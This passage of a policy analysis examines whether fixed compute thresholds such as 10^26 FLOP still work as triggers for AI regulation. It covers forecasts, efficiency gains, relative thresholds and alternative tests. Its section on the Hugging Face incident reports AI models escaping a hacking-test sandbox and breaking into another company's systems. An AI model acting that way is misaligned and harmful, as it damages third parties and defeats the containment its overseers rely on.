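Other weaknesses would make the forecasts too low. Both forecasts rely on records of notable models, which cover the frontier well and smaller models badly. Of the 324 or more models that Epoch AI thought likely to exceed 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, only 84 were notable and had a compute estimate. Epoch AI warns that its projections could therefore be too low by a factor of four or more for models two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier. If the largest runs keep growing on trend, 10^26 FLOP will be about that far below the frontier in 2030. The error at 10^26 FLOP should be smaller than a factor of four, since runs of that size will still be expensive enough to count as notable. But someone has to document each model, and that gets harder when there are hundreds.

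Neither forecast counts tuned versions of a model separately. The American state laws require a new report for each substantially modified version, so the number of reports developers publish could be far higher than the number of models in either forecast.

Epoch AI also leaves out the effect of regulation on developers' choices. A developer whose planned run would end slightly above a threshold has a reason to stop just below it, and as algorithms improve each year, the developer gives up less capability by doing so.

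## Whether compute thresholds still work as regulatory triggers

A fixed compute threshold can fail by covering more models than a regulator can supervise, or by missing capable models trained with less compute. Missed models now look like the bigger problem, at least for the American laws, although the 2025 forecasts pointed to too many models being covered.

### Too many models to supervise

Kumar and Manning argue that if governments underestimate how many models their thresholds cover, they may build too little enforcement capacity or burden far more companies than they intended. In their median forecast, the number of models above the EU threshold rises sevenfold in four years, to 165 at the end of 2028.

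The number of models overstates the regulatory work, because legal duties fall on developers. Twelve developers made the 33 models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 count. Only xAI, and possibly Anthropic, had a model above 10^26 FLOP then. OpenAI now has one too, if the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right. At the mid-2025 ratio of just under three models per developer, 165 models would mean about 60 developers. The real number would probably be lower, since companies already above the threshold keep adding models. The forecasts are also cumulative, so they include models that developers have withdrawn.

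Some models exceed a threshold but fall outside the law, though fewer than seemed likely in April 2025. At that time, Kumar and Manning were unsure whether the EU act would cover image and video generators, or models released before August 2025. The EU rules now cover both, but apply to the older models only from August 2027. The exemption for models that developers offer only outside Europe has mattered little so far, since only four of the 33 models came from Chinese developers.

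Regulators can also handle a long list by requiring little of most companies on it, as the state laws do with their revenue test. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check the claims. Covering a few models unnecessarily does little harm under such a law. It would do more harm if the law required outside testing of every covered model, so the case for a narrow threshold gets stronger as the duties get heavier.

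### Capable models below the threshold

The opposite objection predates all of the state laws. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. He warned in his veto message that a focus on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The computer scientist Sara Hooker had similarly argued that summer, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly.

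A year later, Newsom signed *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a compute threshold. In the bill's findings, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation.

Better algorithms are the main reason to expect fixed compute thresholds to work less well over time. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* cites a rule of thumb that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, and concludes that a static threshold will miss powerful new models while still flagging older, inefficient ones. At that rate, a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden signed the executive order, would need about 2 × 10^25 by December 2026.

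Until recently, the evidence for this came mostly from trends. The best direct evidence is a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish on 4 December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some used considerably less. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude takes to train. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs don't get much bigger.

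The disclosure has large gaps. McCandlish gave no figures for individual models and didn't explain how Anthropic counts. He later clarified that the total includes post-training, according to the LessWrong user backslashN, which rules out the simplest way for the number to mislead. Two other accounting choices could still matter:

- **Number format.** Chips have typically performed 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so the same cluster gets through twice as many operations in the same time. California's law counts every operation equally. A developer that converted its total to 16-bit equivalents would report half as many.
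- **Learning from a larger model.** In the thread that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov speculates that Anthropic may have trained Claude Opus 4.8 partly by distillation, which means using a larger model's outputs to teach a smaller one. The larger model would be Mythos 5. If so, the total for Opus 4.8 depends on whether Anthropic included any of the compute behind Mythos.

Whether Anthropic distilled its efficient models from a much larger one also matters for regulators. If the efficient models depend on the larger one, the threshold still covers the source of their capabilities. But if Anthropic could have trained them without the larger model, a company with no model above 10^26 FLOP could train similar ones.

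Even when the law covers a company, it may cover few of its models. Suppose Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed 10^26. Anthropic is then a large frontier developer under California law and must publish a safety framework. But it must publish a report at release only for its frontier models, so its models below the threshold don't need one, however capable they are.

backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a dangerous model might need only a cluster too small to monitor. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that Anthropic's methods became about three times as efficient during 2026. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is also a guess, that year's gains would bring the compute needed for an equally capable model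 down to about 10^26, the American threshold.

### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish also said relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

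That threshold seems to have been about harm. KQED explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. On this account, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the incident even if every model involved had been trained with 10^27 FLOP. McCandlish's explanation could also be true if the models were below 10^26 FLOP, but OpenAI hasn't published their training compute. The incident is therefore much better evidence that SB 53's reporting rules are narrow than that its compute threshold is too high.

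At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". When developers keep their training compute secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company that files no report is breaking the law or has no covered model.

### Raising or lowering the number

Raising a threshold would reduce the number of covered models, but perhaps not for long. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 4.6 times a year, the largest training run would become ten times bigger in about 18 months. But the largest estimate for a known run only doubled in the 20 months between Grok-3 and the October 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace a tenfold increase would take about five years.

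If the American laws raised their threshold to 10^27 FLOP, they would cover no model with a published compute estimate, since the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is just under that figure. If the EU raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, and the EU would have to designate them individually.

Anthropic, by contrast, wants a lower threshold. It called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers' models, IT之家 reports. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so has more models between the two thresholds.

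David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed 10^25 FLOP cutoff on 30 November. He argued that well-funded laboratories could absorb its costs more easily than smaller firms and independent developers could, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cutoff.

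Sacks is right that smaller companies can reach 10^25 FLOP, since Inflection and Mistral are already on Epoch AI's list. But Anthropic's proposal is for large developers, so most of this objection won't apply if the final rules keep that limit. McCandlish's disclosure four days later also weakens the comparison with 10^27, because Anthropic used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP for most of the year's Claude models.

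A lower threshold would become outdated too. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, a tenfold cut offsets about four and a half years of progress. If efficiency triples every year, the rate Nesov guesses for Anthropic in 2026, the same cut offsets about two years.

How quickly a government can revise the number therefore matters as much as the number. California gave up a quick way to do this. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but the final law leaves any change to the legislature, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the law's yearly review as a response to "scope creep", in which more developers come under the law as compute grows. After the Anthropic disclosure,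 the department has at least as much reason to consider the opposite problem.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A frontier-connected threshold would cover models whose training compute is within a set distance of the largest training run to date, so it would rise automatically as the largest run grew. Kumar and Manning examine one set at a tenth of the largest run. In their median forecast, it would newly cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number added each year under the fixed EU threshold would more than double.

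The number stays stable because it depends on how developers divide up training compute, and the total amount cancels out. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, about 90% of the compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If those models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average one uses about 39% as much compute as the largest. Dividing the 90% by the size of an average model gives a simple approximation:

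models covered per year ≈ 2.3 ÷ the largest model's share of that year's training compute

The covered range has room for about 15 models if the largest model takes 15% of the compute, and about six if it takes 40%.

That share is hard to predict, so the forecast is imprecise, though stable. Among notable models, GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the training compute in 2020, while Google's Minerva, the largest model of 2022, accounted for 15%. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scale, which would push the share down and the count up. Their 90% interval runs from 6 to 35 models a year. A regulator planning for 15 could get less than half or more than twice as many, but it wouldn't face a backlog that grows every year.

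The main objection to a threshold set relative to the largest training run is that risk may depend on a model's absolute capabilities. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon doesn't become safer when another company trains a model ten times larger, but a purely relative rule could stop covering it. Such a rule also does nothing about efficient models. The largest known run used nearly 10^27 FLOP, so a threshold at a tenth of that would currently be almost exactly 10^26 and would miss most of the Claude models that the American laws miss.

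A threshold set relative to the largest training run is hard to apply because developers keep the size of their runs secret. A company planning a run also couldn't be sure whether the law would cover its model, because a competitor might finish a larger one first and raise the threshold. A regulator could solve part of this by collecting the figures confidentially and announcing a new threshold once a year, with a fixed minimum so that dangerous older models stay covered.

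### Adding other tests

Revenue tests are easy to administer and protect small companies. But they assume that a small company's model is less of a concern, and the legislature, in its findings for SB 53, doubted that this will remain true. The cutoff is also a natural target for lobbying. According to a later analysis by the same Assembly committee, California's legislators responded to opposition by raising the revenue figure for large developers and dropping a requirement for independent audits.

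A capability test would be the most direct way to catch models that compute thresholds miss, since it measures what a model can do. McCandlish favours taking capabilities into account, along with how much AI is speeding up AI research. But regulators would lose the early warning that compute provides, because a developer can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists.

Pretraining loss is a possible compromise. It measures how badly a raw model predicts text, before any reinforcement learning. Because it falls when developers improve their algorithms as well as when they add compute, it would register efficient models that a compute threshold misses. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set themselves limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026),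 Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss also misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at coding and scientific problem-solving. Both Pachocki and Kaplan are discussing voluntary limits, and no law uses loss as a trigger.

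Lawmakers could also combine several tests. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists training compute above 10^26 FLOP alongside company valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue and number of AI employees. It adds a separate capability requirement and lets a commission adjust the compute figure. More criteria make it harder to miss an important developer but give companies more definitions to dispute. Several of these criteria also measure the size of a business rather than the danger of a model.

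California may end up relying less on compute. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a report on 18 November that recommends state-set baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and emergency shutdown powers. It also recommends authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of the announced recommendations changes the 10^26 figure. But standards that apply to all companies would not need a compute threshold, and a cap on self-improvement would depend on how a company uses its models, whatever their size. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement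 the recommendations. If independent testing becomes mandatory for every AI company, the state will need a way to decide which models to test first, and it could still use training compute for that.
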